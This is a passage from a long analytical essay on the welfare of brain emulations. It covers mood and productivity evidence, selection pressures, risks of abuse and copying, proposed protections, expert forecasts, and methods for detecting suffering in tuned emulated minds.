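Good sales might have made the workers happy, rather than happiness raising sales, so the researchers looked at changes in mood caused by the weather. Gloomy days lowered workers' moods more in buildings with more windows, and the weather at a call centre should not have affected what customers bought, because they called from all over the country. Workers still sold more when better weather improved their mood. Most of the gain came from persuading a larger share of callers to buy, and some from handling more calls per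 hour. Daylight could also have made workers more alert without making them happier, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

A newer experiment deals more directly with the money worries an em on a subsistence wage might have. Supreet Kaur and colleagues (2025) studied poor workers in India who made disposable plates from leaves and earned a fixed amount per plate. The researchers paid some workers part of their wages early. These workers promptly settled debts and bought household essentials, and their output then rose by 7%, although the rate per plate had not changed. They also made fewer careless mistakes. The gains were largest among the poorest. If worrying about money has the same effect on the emulated lawyer, who lies awake wondering whether she will have work next month, her employer would profit from relieving that worry.

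There is also some evidence for Bostrom's glum worker. In 2009, Joseph Forgas and colleagues put ten small, odd objects on the counter of a Sydney shop and asked customers on their way out what they had seen. Customers remembered more on dismal days, when they were in a worse mood, than on sunny ones. Other experiments by Forgas suggest that mild sadness makes people more attentive to detail and harder to fool. These studies are small, and remembering trinkets is very different from checking leases, but the results are consistent with the finding that the British students became faster but not more accurate. Selling to people may go best in a different mood from proofreading.

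Together, the experiments favour contentment, and by a good deal more than 1%, but they all compared moods within the ordinary human range, for minutes or months. An operator with Hanson's thousand useful adjustments would be comparing the best contented worker anyone could make with the best anxious one, and no experiment has tested anything close to either. Still, it is encouraging that misery seems to interfere with work in several unrelated ways, by disturbing sleep, taking up attention and sapping motivation. To make a distressed worker profitable, an operator would have to find a form of distress that did none of these things.

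### Copies saved at their best

An employer could spare the lawyer her evening fatigue by starting a fresh copy of her for each short task. Shulman gives a commercial reason to do this. Human output varies so much with tiredness, boredom and distraction that productivity might rise severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour if employers used only copies saved at their most productive moment and deleted each one when its task was done.

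The lawyer probably works best mid-morning, after a good night's sleep, on a clause that interests her, rather than when she is exhausted or fed up. An employer who cared only about output would then run thousands of rested, absorbed copies of her and no tired ones. But if she worked best in the hour before a deadline, when she was frightened of her manager, the same employer would run thousands of frightened copies.

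Shulman's copies also have to accept deletion. He expects employers to look for people who don't mind it, test their loyalty in staged situations, and build what he calls superorganisms, groups of related ems ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that contracts would mostly serve the same purpose. An em could agree, before being copied, that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. He adds that using a single saved version for everything would hold back innovation, because copies that learn different jobs cannot easily combine their knowledge, and the version that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. If Hanson is right, many ems would live long enough to get tired, and their employers would have to deal with fatigue in some other way.

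Shulman is more worried about the experiments. If some alteration made ems more productive but also more likely to go insane, a firm that refused to use it could fall behind and fail. The firm's interests would then conflict with the ems', because it could delete the copies that went insane and still make money from the rest.

### What a 1% difference does

Even a small difference in output could eventually determine whether most ems are contented or distressed. Suppose a contented lineage and a distressed lineage start with equal numbers of ems, and each grows in proportion to its output in every round of copying. If contented ems produce r times as much as distressed ones, the contented share of the population after n rounds is rⁿ / (1 + rⁿ). For example, r is 0.99 if contented ems are 1% less productive.

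| Rounds of copying | Contented share if contentment costs 1% | If it costs 0.1% | If it adds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 | 44.0% | 49.4% | 55.9% |
| 100 | 26.8% | 47.5% | 73.0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37.7% | 99.3% |

After 500 rounds, contented ems have either nearly vanished or nearly taken over, depending only on whether contentment lowers or raises output by 1%. The studies of mood and output could not have detected an effect that small in human workers.

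How quickly this happens depends on the length of a round. Hanson expects the em economy to double about once a month, and the whole era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. With one round per month, the less productive contented lineage's share would fall only from 50% to 44% in two years. But competition could be much faster. A firm that rents computers by the hour can replace its whole workforce with a better lineage overnight, and Shulman argues that at subsistence wages even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid another for the hardware both need to exist.

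The calculation also assumes only one kind of job and lineages that never change. If anxious ems made better proofreaders and happy ones made better sellers, both would survive. An operator who discovered that the distressed lineage worked slightly better would probably try to find out why, hoping to give a contented em the same advantage.

A small effect is also easy to counteract. A government could more than cancel a 1% advantage by charging employers 2% of output for running distressed workers. Shulman warns that countries without such rules might outgrow those with them. If a 1% advantage compounded monthly, a country that allowed distress would be about 27% ahead after two years. That lead would be enough to worry a defence ministry, but perhaps not enough to make a rule impossible.

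In a note added to *True Em Grit*, Hanson guesses that employers would put little effort into selecting for temperament and would select mostly for ability, since farming has already made humans adaptable enough to put up with low incomes and regimented work. Rough arithmetic supports him. If ability follows a bell curve and is unrelated to cheerfulness, the ablest person among the most cheerful tenth of the world's eight billion people would be nearly 0.4 standard deviations less able than the ablest person overall, equivalent to five or six IQ points. That is a large loss if cheerfulness contributes nothing to the work, and a firm would do better to copy the ablest person and then tune her mood.

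### Competition that goes beyond human minds

Over a longer period, competition might eliminate enjoyment altogether. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) calls this scenario "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People value humour, love, games, art and conversation partly because liking such things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Some of these pleasures may have begun as extravagant displays, like a peacock's tail, that proved a person was fit or had resources to spare. If nobody needs such proof any more, the fittest worker could be one who does repetitive work without a break and cares about nothing else.

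In his other scenario, the "Mindless Outsourcers", uploads gradually hand over parts of their own thinking. An upload doesn't need to be good at arithmetic if it can rent a better arithmetic module, and the same might be true of language, or even of decisions about its own life. Uploads that insist on thinking for themselves lose out to those that don't. The result could be a highly sophisticated economy in which nothing is conscious.

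This would require people to separate a mind into parts and make the parts of different minds work together, which goes well beyond the limited tweaks that Hanson allows. Bostrom accepts that it may not work, since a mathematics module might work only with the particular language module it developed with. But he sees no good reason to be confident that it would fail, because minds like ours may be the best arrangement only for living neurons, which nobody can copy or rewire at will.

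Drudges could still suffer, and so could an upload that had outsourced its arithmetic and small talk but could still feel dread. A module that only added figures presumably could not. If the pursuit of profit led firms to outsource all work to such modules, the workers would neither suffer nor be content.

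## How much suffering could a few badly treated ems add?

Most employers might keep their ems contented for profit, but that motive wouldn't restrain a thief, a sadist or a careless researcher. There would probably be few such people, and they might have few victims. The amount of suffering they caused would depend on how fast the victims ran and how many copies of them there were.

### What "rare" could mean

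Someone who says that suffering among ems would be rare could mean that few ems suffer, that a typical em spends little of its life suffering, or that there is little suffering in total. For humans these distinctions seldom matter much, because we all live at the same speed and nobody can copy us.

Suppose someone mistreats one em in 10,000 and runs it 1,000 times as fast as the rest. While each of the other 9,999 lives through one hour, the victim lives through 1,000. Its share of all subjective time is 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,999), or about 9%. In general, if abusers mistreat a fraction p of all ems and run them k times as fast as the others, the victims' share of subjective time is pk / (pk + 1 − p).

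| Ems mistreated | Same speed as the rest | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |

Copying can multiply a brief experience. If an operator saved the emulated lawyer just before a minute of terror and ran that minute a million times, each copy would remember one bad minute at most, but together they would live through nearly two years of terror. It is hard to say whether exact repeats should count separately. *Replication Ethics* (2017) discusses how much ethical weight several emulations of one brain should carry. But if the runs differed even slightly, it would be hard to deny that they were a million separate experiences.

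These figures leave out the cost of hardware. If Hanson is right that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, the victim in the 9% example needs about 9% of all the computing power that runs ems. So the share of experience spent in mistreatment is roughly the share of computing power that abusers control, whether they use it for one fast victim or 1,000 slow ones. An abuser with one ordinary computer could cause only a share far below 9%.

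Even if only a tiny share of ems suffered, the total suffering could be very large. In a population of ten billion ems, one in 10,000 is a million. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If only one in a trillion of those were in torment, there would be ten trillion victims, more than eighty times the number of people ever born. Sotala and Gloor define an astronomical suffering outcome as one where a fraction of a population suffers so badly that the total exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history, and a net suffering outcome as one where mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones. If few ems suffered, that would rule out a net suffering outcome but not an astronomical one.

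### Who might mistreat ems, and how many people it would take

A thief would need to copy the lawyer only once. She would go on checking leases without knowing that anyone had copied her. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Anders Sandberg's warning that ems could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". If the thief published the file, anyone with enough computing power could abuse a copy of her, and nobody could be sure they had found every copy.

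IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* describes an extreme case from Richard Morgan's novels, where a sadist with a bootleg copy of someone's mind could torture thousands of copies of them forever. People who might be scanned one day have a similar worry. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people working on preserving the dying for later revival, mentions the danger that a person's mind could be run by someone who doesn't have their interests at heart. It adds that this might alarm people more if they believe the emulation would really be them.

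One person acting in private could torture many ems. If one person in a million wanted to do this, there would be about 8,000 offenders today, and if each ran 100 stolen copies, they would have 800,000 victims. Cruelty as entertainment requires many more participants. Sotala and Gloor point to Roman gladiator fights and imagine online games whose minor characters are conscious. Players of ordinary computer games often kill thousands of opponents, so a popular game of this kind could have far more victims than players.

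Against this, Sotala and Gloor cite a writer named West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Farmers keep animals in factory farms because it is cheap, and they might stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. This is a good reason to doubt that games would use ems. Ordinary AI systems can already play a character, probably for much less than it would cost to emulate a brain, and most players wouldn't care whether the character felt anything. But a sadist might want a real victim rather than an imitation.

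Using pain to manage ems probably wouldn't be profitable, but people also punish for revenge or because they think wrongdoers deserve it. Sotala and Gloor note that many people today still want criminals to suffer severely, and they suggest that a future society might keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them. A kilo-em could serve a 1,000-year sentence in one calendar year, and because it need not die as a human prisoner would, the state could then start the sentence again. Official punishment on this scale would normally need the support, or at least the indifference, of much of the public, but a dictator who controlled the servers could do it with a few technicians.

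One laboratory could cause a lot of suffering without any cruelty. Testing each of the 10,080 single changes to serotonin receptors on a copy of the lawyer for eight weeks would take about 1,500 subjective years. If most of the changes did harm, as Shulman expects, the researchers might put their copies through centuries of misery unless they stopped the bad trials early. The lawyer could do little if they also ignored her refusal to take part.

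Damaged early emulations could suffer even if nobody meant to harm them. A flawed scan might leave an em in constant distress and unable to speak, so it could not report what was wrong. Its makers might then load the same scan thousands of times while they looked for the fault. Each attempt could create another suffering em, whereas a doctor's mistake usually harms one patient.

### Sandberg on what we would owe to emulations

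Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy. Because it is hard to prove whether software suffers, he thinks researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail.

Researchers could set the assumption aside if they had evidence against it. For example, Sandberg says in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* that if the electrical activity inside the emulation looked nothing like the real animal's, the simulation would not be close enough to worry about. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation was unconscious, but he finds that case more troubling.

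The virtual painkillers he proposes for emulated animals would leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Ars Technica observes that this assumes pain is the only way an animal can suffer. A mouse that feels no pain might still be frightened or bored, and Gizmodo notes that researchers might have to make virtual worlds more interesting for the minds in them.

The principle of analogy protects an emulation only as well as we already protect the original. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most. If the law treated an emulated mouse like a real one, the Act would give it no protection. The principle would protect a human emulation much better, because strict rules limit what researchers may do to people.

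Those rules would also make damaged human emulations very hard to deal with. Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, argues that if it would be wrong to end a human patient's life, it would be wrong to delete an emulation in the same condition. A project could end up with many emulation "patients" that used a lot of computing power, taught the researchers nothing and had no realistic chance of a cure. He says we would have a duty to care for them, but he leaves open whether researchers could store them while working on a better version.

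Storage seems the best of these options. A paused em doesn't suffer, costs very little to keep, and can still benefit if someone later learns how to repair it. But an em that nobody ever restarts is no better off than a deleted one, and its makers would have little reason to spend money on restarting it. The principle of analogy is also less helpful for these ems than for healthy ones, because we can infer little from a healthy person's mental properties about what a badly damaged copy of her brain would feel.

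### Karnofsky on who sets the rules

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, thinks a world of "digital people" (his term for conscious simulations of particular humans) could be far better or far worse than ours. Control of their surroundings could free them from disease and violence, but it could also give someone else almost unlimited power over them.

Karnofsky's main example of a bad rule is that whoever owns a server may run anything on it. People could then copy someone and experiment on the copies, force them to work, or release them for others to abuse. Under this rule, the lawyer's treatment would depend on the character of everyone who ever obtained her file.

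Karnofsky also worries that bad rules could last. Human dictators grow old, and their subjects can rebel. A ruler of digital people could program their world to return to an earlier state whenever he was about to lose power. Someone outside could still destroy or hack the server, but after a long period of space travel it might be light-years from anyone who cared. The same technique could permanently prevent dictatorship, so he thinks the initial rules might matter more than anything people did later.

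Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* outlines a better start, which it describes as somewhat optimistic. In this scenario, digital people have full legal rights and are nobody's property. Each begins with some money and a prepaid contract that guarantees computing for decades. The owner of their server cannot make significant changes to their surroundings without their consent, and must stop running anyone who asks to stop existing. People may copy themselves only if they can give each copy similar guarantees.

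### Protections and how they could fail

To explain why ems would need protection, Chomanski imagines a genie that offers a man named Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child. The child would probably have a decent life, but an implant would let Balthasar alone change its mood and intelligence, or kill it, by pressing a button. Accepting would be permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world were reliably just, but clearly wrong if most people there enjoyed cruelty. If they were ordinary people, who are mostly self-interested, Chomanski thinks the answer would depend on what institutions would stop Balthasar from abusing his power.

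Legal rights would protect ems only if someone enforced them, and Chomanski argues that officials are as self-interested and ignorant as the people they supervise. Industry could capture an agency that licensed the makers of ems. He cites several studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and says there is little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects. He also doubts that voters would learn enough about ems to notice when the law failed to protect them.

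This seems too pessimistic. Police fail to prevent many assaults, but few people would conclude that laws against assault are useless. Legal rights would probably stop a respectable company from openly torturing its workers, but they would do much less to protect a stolen copy in somebody's basement, because neither the police nor the original lawyer would know it was there. Companies might also hide suffering instead of preventing it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that a company holding an emulation would have an incentive to keep it from appearing to suffer.

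Secure hardware could make ems harder to steal. Sandberg suggests that ems should own the computers they run on, or have legal protection over them, since those computers are in a sense their bodies. He also suggests encrypting the simulation and using tamper-resistant hardware. But an abuser could also use encryption to hide his victims from inspectors, and a thief who got an unencrypted copy could run it on any machine powerful enough.

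How much security would help depends partly on whether computing time can be protected from theft, which nobody has settled. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, think emulation would be comparatively safe if people could enforce property rights in computing time, and more dangerous if it were easy to steal. They tentatively favour publishing the methods and software openly, but warn that this could backfire if computers cannot be made secure. A torturer who could steal computing time would no longer face the main limit on how many victims he could run.

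Karnofsky's conditions on copying would prevent people from carelessly creating ems that nobody could support. But thieves would ignore the conditions, and honest employers would find them expensive. The lawyer's firm would have to guarantee a long life to each copy it started for an hour's work, which would make most of Hanson's short-lived workers unaffordable. Firms would therefore press governments to weaken the conditions, or move to countries without them.

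If an em could choose to exit an abusive situation, its protection would depend less on others noticing the abuse. Karnofsky's version of this exit is the right to be switched off. Chomanski would rather let ems leave and go on living. He proposes that they hire competing protection agencies or choose their citizenship freely, so that agencies and governments would have to treat them well to keep receiving their money. Agencies would also have a reason to look for mistreated ems, since each could become a customer.

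Chomanski's proposal requires ems to have money left over, and at a subsistence wage they would have almost none. The worst-treated ems would be the least able to pay, or even to call for help. An abuser could cut a stolen copy off from the outside world and, if it asked to be switched off, reload it from a moment before it asked. Chomanski admits that animal emulations could not sign contracts or communicate their choices, so he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This could help, but he notes that those people would then profit from finding abuse.

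He also mentions that protection agencies might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. This idea is promising because the total amount of mistreatment depends heavily on computing power. In a world that ran ten billion ems at equal speed, an abuser with 0.1% of the hardware could hold ten million victims, but would have trouble hiding the electricity use. Somebody running 100 copies could probably escape notice. So inspectors might well keep mistreatment from making up a large share of all experience, even if they could not stop every abuser.

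### What experts expect

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts to forecast the welfare of digital minds, meaning any computer systems capable of subjective experience. Of the 67 respondents, 52 answered a question about the combined welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one appears. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral, the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4. Twenty per cent, or about ten people, expected welfare to be negative overall.

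Participants answered on the assumption that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, so their answers were not forecasts about ems. They thought brain simulations were the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected machine-learning systems to come first. Some of their reasons for pessimism, such as boring work and a lack of legal protection, would also apply to ems. Others apply less well. For example, several participants worried about suffering during training, but a copy of the lawyer would already know the law.

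Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds especially important. The participants also disagreed a good deal, and nobody has experience forecasting this. The reasons participants gave are probably more useful than their numbers. They expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm within a decade of the first digital mind, but thought the public would greatly underestimate how much such minds could suffer or benefit.

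An average also gives little information about the worst-treated minds. An expert who expected 9% of all subjective time to involve mistreatment could still have answered 5 if the other 91% went well enough.

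## How could anyone tell whether a tuned mind was suffering?

An inspector who found a hidden server full of ems would still have to work out whether they were suffering. She could ask them if nobody had altered their brains. But an operator who can tune a brain to stop suffering can probably also tune it to stop complaining, and ems tuned either way would say they were fine.

Even an honest operator could get this wrong. Suppose he tries changes on copies of the lawyer and keeps any after which she reports less worry. If 20 changes would relieve her worry and another 60 would only stop her reporting it, he would keep all 80, and three-quarters of them would leave her as worried as before.

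### What the em says

People's reports of how they feel are useful evidence because people would probably say something else if they felt differently. Suppose the inspector initially thinks the lawyer is equally likely to be contented or distressed. If nobody has altered her, perhaps 90% of contented lawyers would say they were content, and so would 20% of distressed ones, out of pride or fear. If she says she is content, the inspector's estimate that she is should rise from 50% to 82%. But if her operator had searched for changes that stop complaints, 99% of contented lawyers and 95% of distressed ones might say they were content, and the same report should raise the estimate only to 51%.

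Some alterations would damage her credibility less. An operator who had only improved her memory for case law would have had no reason to change what she says about her mood. But an operator would have a very good reason to change it if he would lose his licence for having unhappy workers.

Threats could also make an em's reports unreliable, even without tuning. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that someone could torture an upload without leaving direct physical evidence. He added that uploads might have more conscious control over their faces than we do, so they might not show the small signs people often use to detect lies.

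Anaesthetists already face a version of this problem when paralysed patients wake during surgery. In an experiment reported in 1947, Scott Smith let his colleagues in Utah paralyse him completely with a form of curare and no anaesthetic. He couldn't signal to them, but after he recovered he told them he had been fully conscious throughout. An em could likewise report what it had experienced if its operator reversed a change and left its memories in place.

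But people don't always remember. Only one or two surgical patients in a thousand report afterwards that they were awake. In a 2017 study, Robert Sanders and colleagues used a tight cuff to keep the paralysing drug out of one forearm, so that patients could squeeze a researcher's hand. Of 260 patients, 12 responded after doctors inserted a breathing tube, and five of them signalled that they were in pain. Asking people afterwards therefore probably misses most of these episodes. An em's operator could similarly leave the em one way to complain that the tuning didn't block, but this would work only if the tuning hadn't changed what the em wanted to signal.

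### What the em chooses

Choices can be evidence of feelings that a mind doesn't report. Injured mice that kept returning to a chamber where a light silenced their pain cells gave better evidence of relief than mice that merely stopped licking their wounds. But a tuned em may choose differently because the operator has altered its motivation rather than its feelings. Rats, for example, can work for things they show no sign of liking.

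Untuned people's choices don't always show what makes them happy either. In a post quoted on Econlib, Hanson lists research in which people say they would choose money over sleep, a shorter commute, or time with friends, even though they expect the choice to make them less happy. Ems selected for hard work might have an even larger gap between what they choose and what they enjoy.

An em's consent is especially weak evidence when its alternatives are bad. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* suggests that some poor ems facing starvation would agree to extensive experiments on their minds in return for little more than a promise that they would not be left in abject pain. Their agreement would show only that they preferred the experiments to starvation, which could be true even if the experiments harmed them.

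Unlike people, ems could be paused. As a test, an operator could offer to pause the lawyer for the next hour, so that it would pass in an instant for her. If she would give up some pay to skip the hour, she presumably expects not to enjoy it. That wouldn't show, however, that the hour was worse than nothing. Many people would gladly skip a dull flight if they had years of better things ahead, but if they were going to die on landing, they might much prefer the flight to dying before takeoff.

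### Does wanting to live show that life is good?

The most important choice an em could make is whether to go on living. In 2011, Caplan used the same choice in humans to defend having children. He argued that almost everyone, including people who are desperately poor or severely disabled, says they are glad to be alive. He thought their behaviour confirms this, because very few people end their lives although nearly all of them could. He concluded that almost anyone would have agreed to be born if they could have been asked.

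Readers objected that leaving life is much harder than he implies, and that wanting to be alive is different from being happy to be alive. Another reader, J Storrs Hall, thought the argument was even better for intelligent machines, since their builders could make sure they wanted to exist. But if builders can ensure that machines will say they want to exist, their saying so is nearly useless as evidence about how they feel.

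Free disposal might not apply to ems. A miserable em might go on existing because an abuser kept reloading it, and a happy em might choose to end because employers had selected it to accept being ended.

Hanson predicted in 1994 that most uploads would "quickly come to value life even when life is hard or short". He reasoned that competition between copies, as it drove wages down, would select for people with that attitude. His prediction is about what uploads would want, and it leaves open whether they would enjoy their lives.

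Stuart Armstrong, who researched the risks of advanced technology at Oxford, objected that the result could be a world of unhappy uploads that love life. Competition would favour uploads that wanted to live and would work for subsistence pay, whether or not they were happy. Many would also die against their will when they could no longer cover their costs.

Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to believe that the typical animal and human in history had lives not worth living. If so, Hanson said, Armstrong must see himself as a rare exception, and might wonder whether his own existence justified everything his ancestors had suffered. Hanson also argued that any competitive world contains a lot of death in a broad sense, but that individuals need not often be terrified of it, since that depends on their psychology and how they think about ending. Armstrong answered that he would rather those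 lives be better than more numerous. Asked later to compare his scenario with life now, Hanson said it would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to billions of humans with a similar quality of life, which sounded good to him.

That last answer assumes what Armstrong disputes. But Hanson's point about our ancestors is a good one, because natural selection also favoured humans who wanted to stay alive. If selection makes an em's love of life worthless as evidence, our own love of life might be worthless as evidence too.

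Human answers, by contrast, vary. Surveys in the United States and India suggest that perhaps one person in ten has a life with more bad in it than good, and people who lose their jobs become less satisfied. Some people also separate wanting to live from judging that life has been good. A 56-year-old translator who took part in the discussion with Armstrong had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and did not want to die. But the translator could not say whether the good in those 56 years outweighed the bad, and saw no reason to create someone else to live them again.

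In a later forum discussion, one person argued that wanting to live is at least some evidence of a good life, and that wanting more copies of oneself, or a faster speed, would be stronger evidence. Another asked what could count as evidence against a good life, since once copying begins, the ems that want copies will multiply however miserable they are, and observers will always find a population that wants copies. The first person replied that it would be relevant if most ems were slaves whose owners decided when to copy them.

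This is a fair answer, but it only helps to show who made the decision. A better test would be whether an em's love of life changed with its circumstances. An operator could give some copies of the lawyer a month's holiday and leave the others working twelve-hour days, then ask both groups how glad they were to be alive. If both groups were equally enthusiastic, we could learn very little from their answers about how their lives were going.

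It also matters whether the operator selected the em or tuned it. Suppose love of life and happiness have a correlation of 0.5 among ordinary people. Someone chosen for being four standard deviations above average in love of life would then, on average, be two above average in happiness, which is happier than about 98% of people. So selection alone might produce fairly cheerful ems, at least under conditions like ours. But an operator could directly strengthen an em's wish to live without making it any happier.

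In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson tells readers that if they study the details and still want to disown these ems as descendants, he "cannot confidently say you are wrong".

### What its brain is doing

An operator could record every state of an em's brain, which no scanner can do with a living person's. The operator would still find it difficult to know which states are unpleasant.

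In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues described a pattern of human brain activity that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with at least 94% sensitivity and specificity. But they identified it by matching brain scans to people's reports of pain. If a tuned em said that nothing hurt while its brain showed the pattern, an inspector would have to decide whether the em was wrong or the pattern no longer indicated pain.

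In people, too, the pattern doesn't always match the reports. Matthias Zunhammer and colleagues (2018) combined 20 studies of placebo painkillers, with 603 participants. The placebos moderately reduced people's pain ratings but barely changed the pattern. Perhaps they relieved the pain through some process the pattern doesn't capture, or perhaps people partly reported what they expected to feel. Tim Salomons and colleagues (2016) scanned two people born unable to feel pain and found that many of the areas that usually respond to painful stimuli responded in them as well.

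A marker could also become less reliable once an operator started using it. If he kept whichever changes weakened the pattern, he would find some that weakened it without reducing the suffering, just as he found changes that affected only complaints.

### Dancing qualia

Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument offers a way to learn about an em's experiences from how its brain works, as long as nobody has altered the brain much. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. Chalmers uses the argument to support his view that systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences, whether they are made of neurons or silicon. It concerns what an em would feel, whereas his argument about fading consciousness was meant to show that an em would feel something at all.

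The usual example is a person looking at a red apple, but the argument also works for a headache:

1. Suppose the lawyer has a headache, and an electronic copy of her brain with the same organisation feels a pleasant warmth instead.
2. Imagine a series of brains between the two. At each step, electronic parts that do exactly the same job replace no more than a tenth of the brain.
3. Somewhere in the series, her experience must change substantially from one brain to the next.
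4. Install both versions of the part that differs in a single head, with a switch between them. Each time someone flips the switch, her experience should change.
5. Both versions do the same job, so flipping the switch makes no difference to what she says or does. She goes on steadily complaining of a headache.
6. It is very hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could swing between pain and pleasure without noticing. So the electronic copy probably feels something like a headache too.

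Someone who thinks consciousness is essentially biological could accept the strange result. Noticing a change is something brains do, and the new parts would do it exactly as the old ones did, so the lawyer would report nothing unusual. But this reply implies that a rational person's beliefs about her own current pain could be completely wrong, which makes it hard to see why we should trust our own beliefs about pain.

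### Access, monitor, prevent

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley use this argument in a strategy for preventing digital suffering, which they call Access Monitor Prevent.

1. **Access.** People may create an advanced digital mind only if a series of small replacements, each preserving how the brain works, could connect it to a normally functioning human. They mean a conscious, rational adult with no psychiatric condition, cognitive impairment, mind-altering drugs or brain implants. Nobody has to carry out the replacements, but the laws of nature must allow them.
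2. **Monitor.** Its operators watch for the signs that accompany suffering in humans. These include complaints and behaviour, and whatever neuroscientists learn about the brain activity involved.
3. **Prevent.** They keep it out of states with those signs, either by shielding it from things that would distress it or by changing how it responds to them.

The other two steps are useful only because of the first. Without it, an inspector could tell what state a digital mind was in but not how that state felt. If the mind is connected to a human in the right way, the inspector can infer that it feels roughly what the human would feel in the corresponding state. The inference is only rough because a slight change in experience might well go unnoticed, but it is enough to rule out suffering if the corresponding human is clearly not suffering.

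Unlike Chalmers, Saad and Bradley don't claim that every system organised like a brain feels what the brain feels. For example, an antimatter copy of a person could have the same organisation, but nobody could replace the person's parts with the copy's one at a time, because matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact. The argument therefore doesn't show how the copy would feel, and the copy might suffer in ways we would not expect.

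Saad and Bradley think their strategy suits emulation especially well because an emulation copies the organisation of a human brain by design. Programmers who write explicit rules for a machine have no particular reason to reproduce that organisation. Machine learning could reproduce it in principle, but artificial networks differ from brains in their parts, size and layout. There are also so many possible networks that developers would be very unlikely to arrive at a human one by chance. The strict version of the strategy therefore forbids both of these routes to advanced digital minds. They conclude that there is a moral reason to prioritise emulation.

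That would be a lot to ask in 2026, when companies already depend on machine learning. Saad and Bradley accept that the whole world might never follow their strategy, but they think it could still reduce the risk wherever people adopted it.

### Where tuning breaks the connection

For an em with an unaltered brain, the proposal is quite reassuring. The operator could choose the lawyer's surroundings, watch her for distress and respond to it, and the inspector could interpret the results much as she would for a human. But the strict version does not allow the operator to remove a "pain center", because the altered em would not correspond to any normally functioning human. It therefore excludes many of the ems whose reports would be hardest to trust.

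Saad and Bradley consider several ways to relax the rule, such as allowing comparison with a wider range of people, including those taking certain drugs. If a change did to the lawyer what morphine does to a patient, she would be connected to a human on morphine, and the inspector could ask such a person how it felt. Similarly, the inspector could ask Jo Cameron about a change that copied her genes. The evidence would be only as good as these people's reports, but nobody has tuned them to sound content.

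Operators could also proceed in small steps, making a modest change to an approved mind, such as a 1% improvement in memory, and then treating the result as the starting point for the next change. Testing changes separately should make it easier to notice if one of them caused suffering. But Saad and Bradley admit that confidence would weaken by an unknown amount with each round. Doubling an em's memory would take 70 rounds. If each had a 1% chance of introducing unnoticed suffering, the chance of avoiding it throughout would be only about 50%.

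They also suggest rules for judging experiences that no human has had. One is that if neither of two experiences involves suffering, no experience between them does either. If the lawyer's ordinary calm and a meditator's much deeper calm were both free of suffering, a tuned calm halfway between them should be too. This seems plausible, but applying it would require a map of how brain states correspond to experiences, and neuroscientists have only begun to make one.

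Checking the connection would be difficult even for an untuned em. Building the intermediate brains would create minds that nobody is yet allowed to create. Engineers would instead have to show theoretically that the replacements were possible, perhaps by proving that each artificial neuron behaves like the original. Simpler ems would be easier to check, but simplifying them could weaken the connection to a human.

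### The lawyer who stopped complaining

Suppose the lawyer lies awake until one in the morning and tells anyone who asks that she is frightened of losing her job. Her operator saved her state at ten, so he reruns the night from that point with a second copy that has one setting changed. This copy says she is fine. An inspector with the saved original and complete records of both runs wants to know whether the change ended the worry or only stopped the copy from reporting it.

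| What the inspector checks | If the worry has ended | If only the complaints have ended |
|---|---|---|
| When does she fall asleep? | Soon after going to bed | At about one, like the original |
| Would she give up an hour's pay to be paused until morning? | Probably not | Yes, unless the change also affected her choices |
| Where do the two records first differ? | In activity that starts or sustains the worry | In activity that produces speech |
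| What does she remember if the operator undoes the change in the morning? | A calm night | Being frightened and unable to say so |

Sleep is the weakest of these tests, because a change that worked like a sedative could put her to sleep while she was still frightened. Her answer about the pause is a slightly better test, but the operator might have altered her choices along with her words.

Comparing the records is much more informative, because the inspector can trace every difference between the two nights to the change. If all the activity that accompanied fear in the original continues in the second copy, and the two differ only in the steps that turn a thought into speech, then only the reporting has ended, since it would be very odd if blocking a complaint had cured the fear behind it.

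The opposite finding is less conclusive. If the activity that sustained her worry has stopped, that particular worry has probably gone, but the records can't show directly how the new activity feels. The change might have replaced a sharp fear of unemployment with a dull dread.

The inspector should therefore also question the lawyer after the operator has undone the change. Nobody has had a reason to alter the restored lawyer, and she can compare the tuned night with her ordinary ones. She might have forgotten any fear, as many patients apparently forget being awake during surgery, so the inspector should also ask about details unrelated to her mood. If she remembers the rain on the window, what she read in bed, and feeling calm, then her memory was probably working and she probably was calm.

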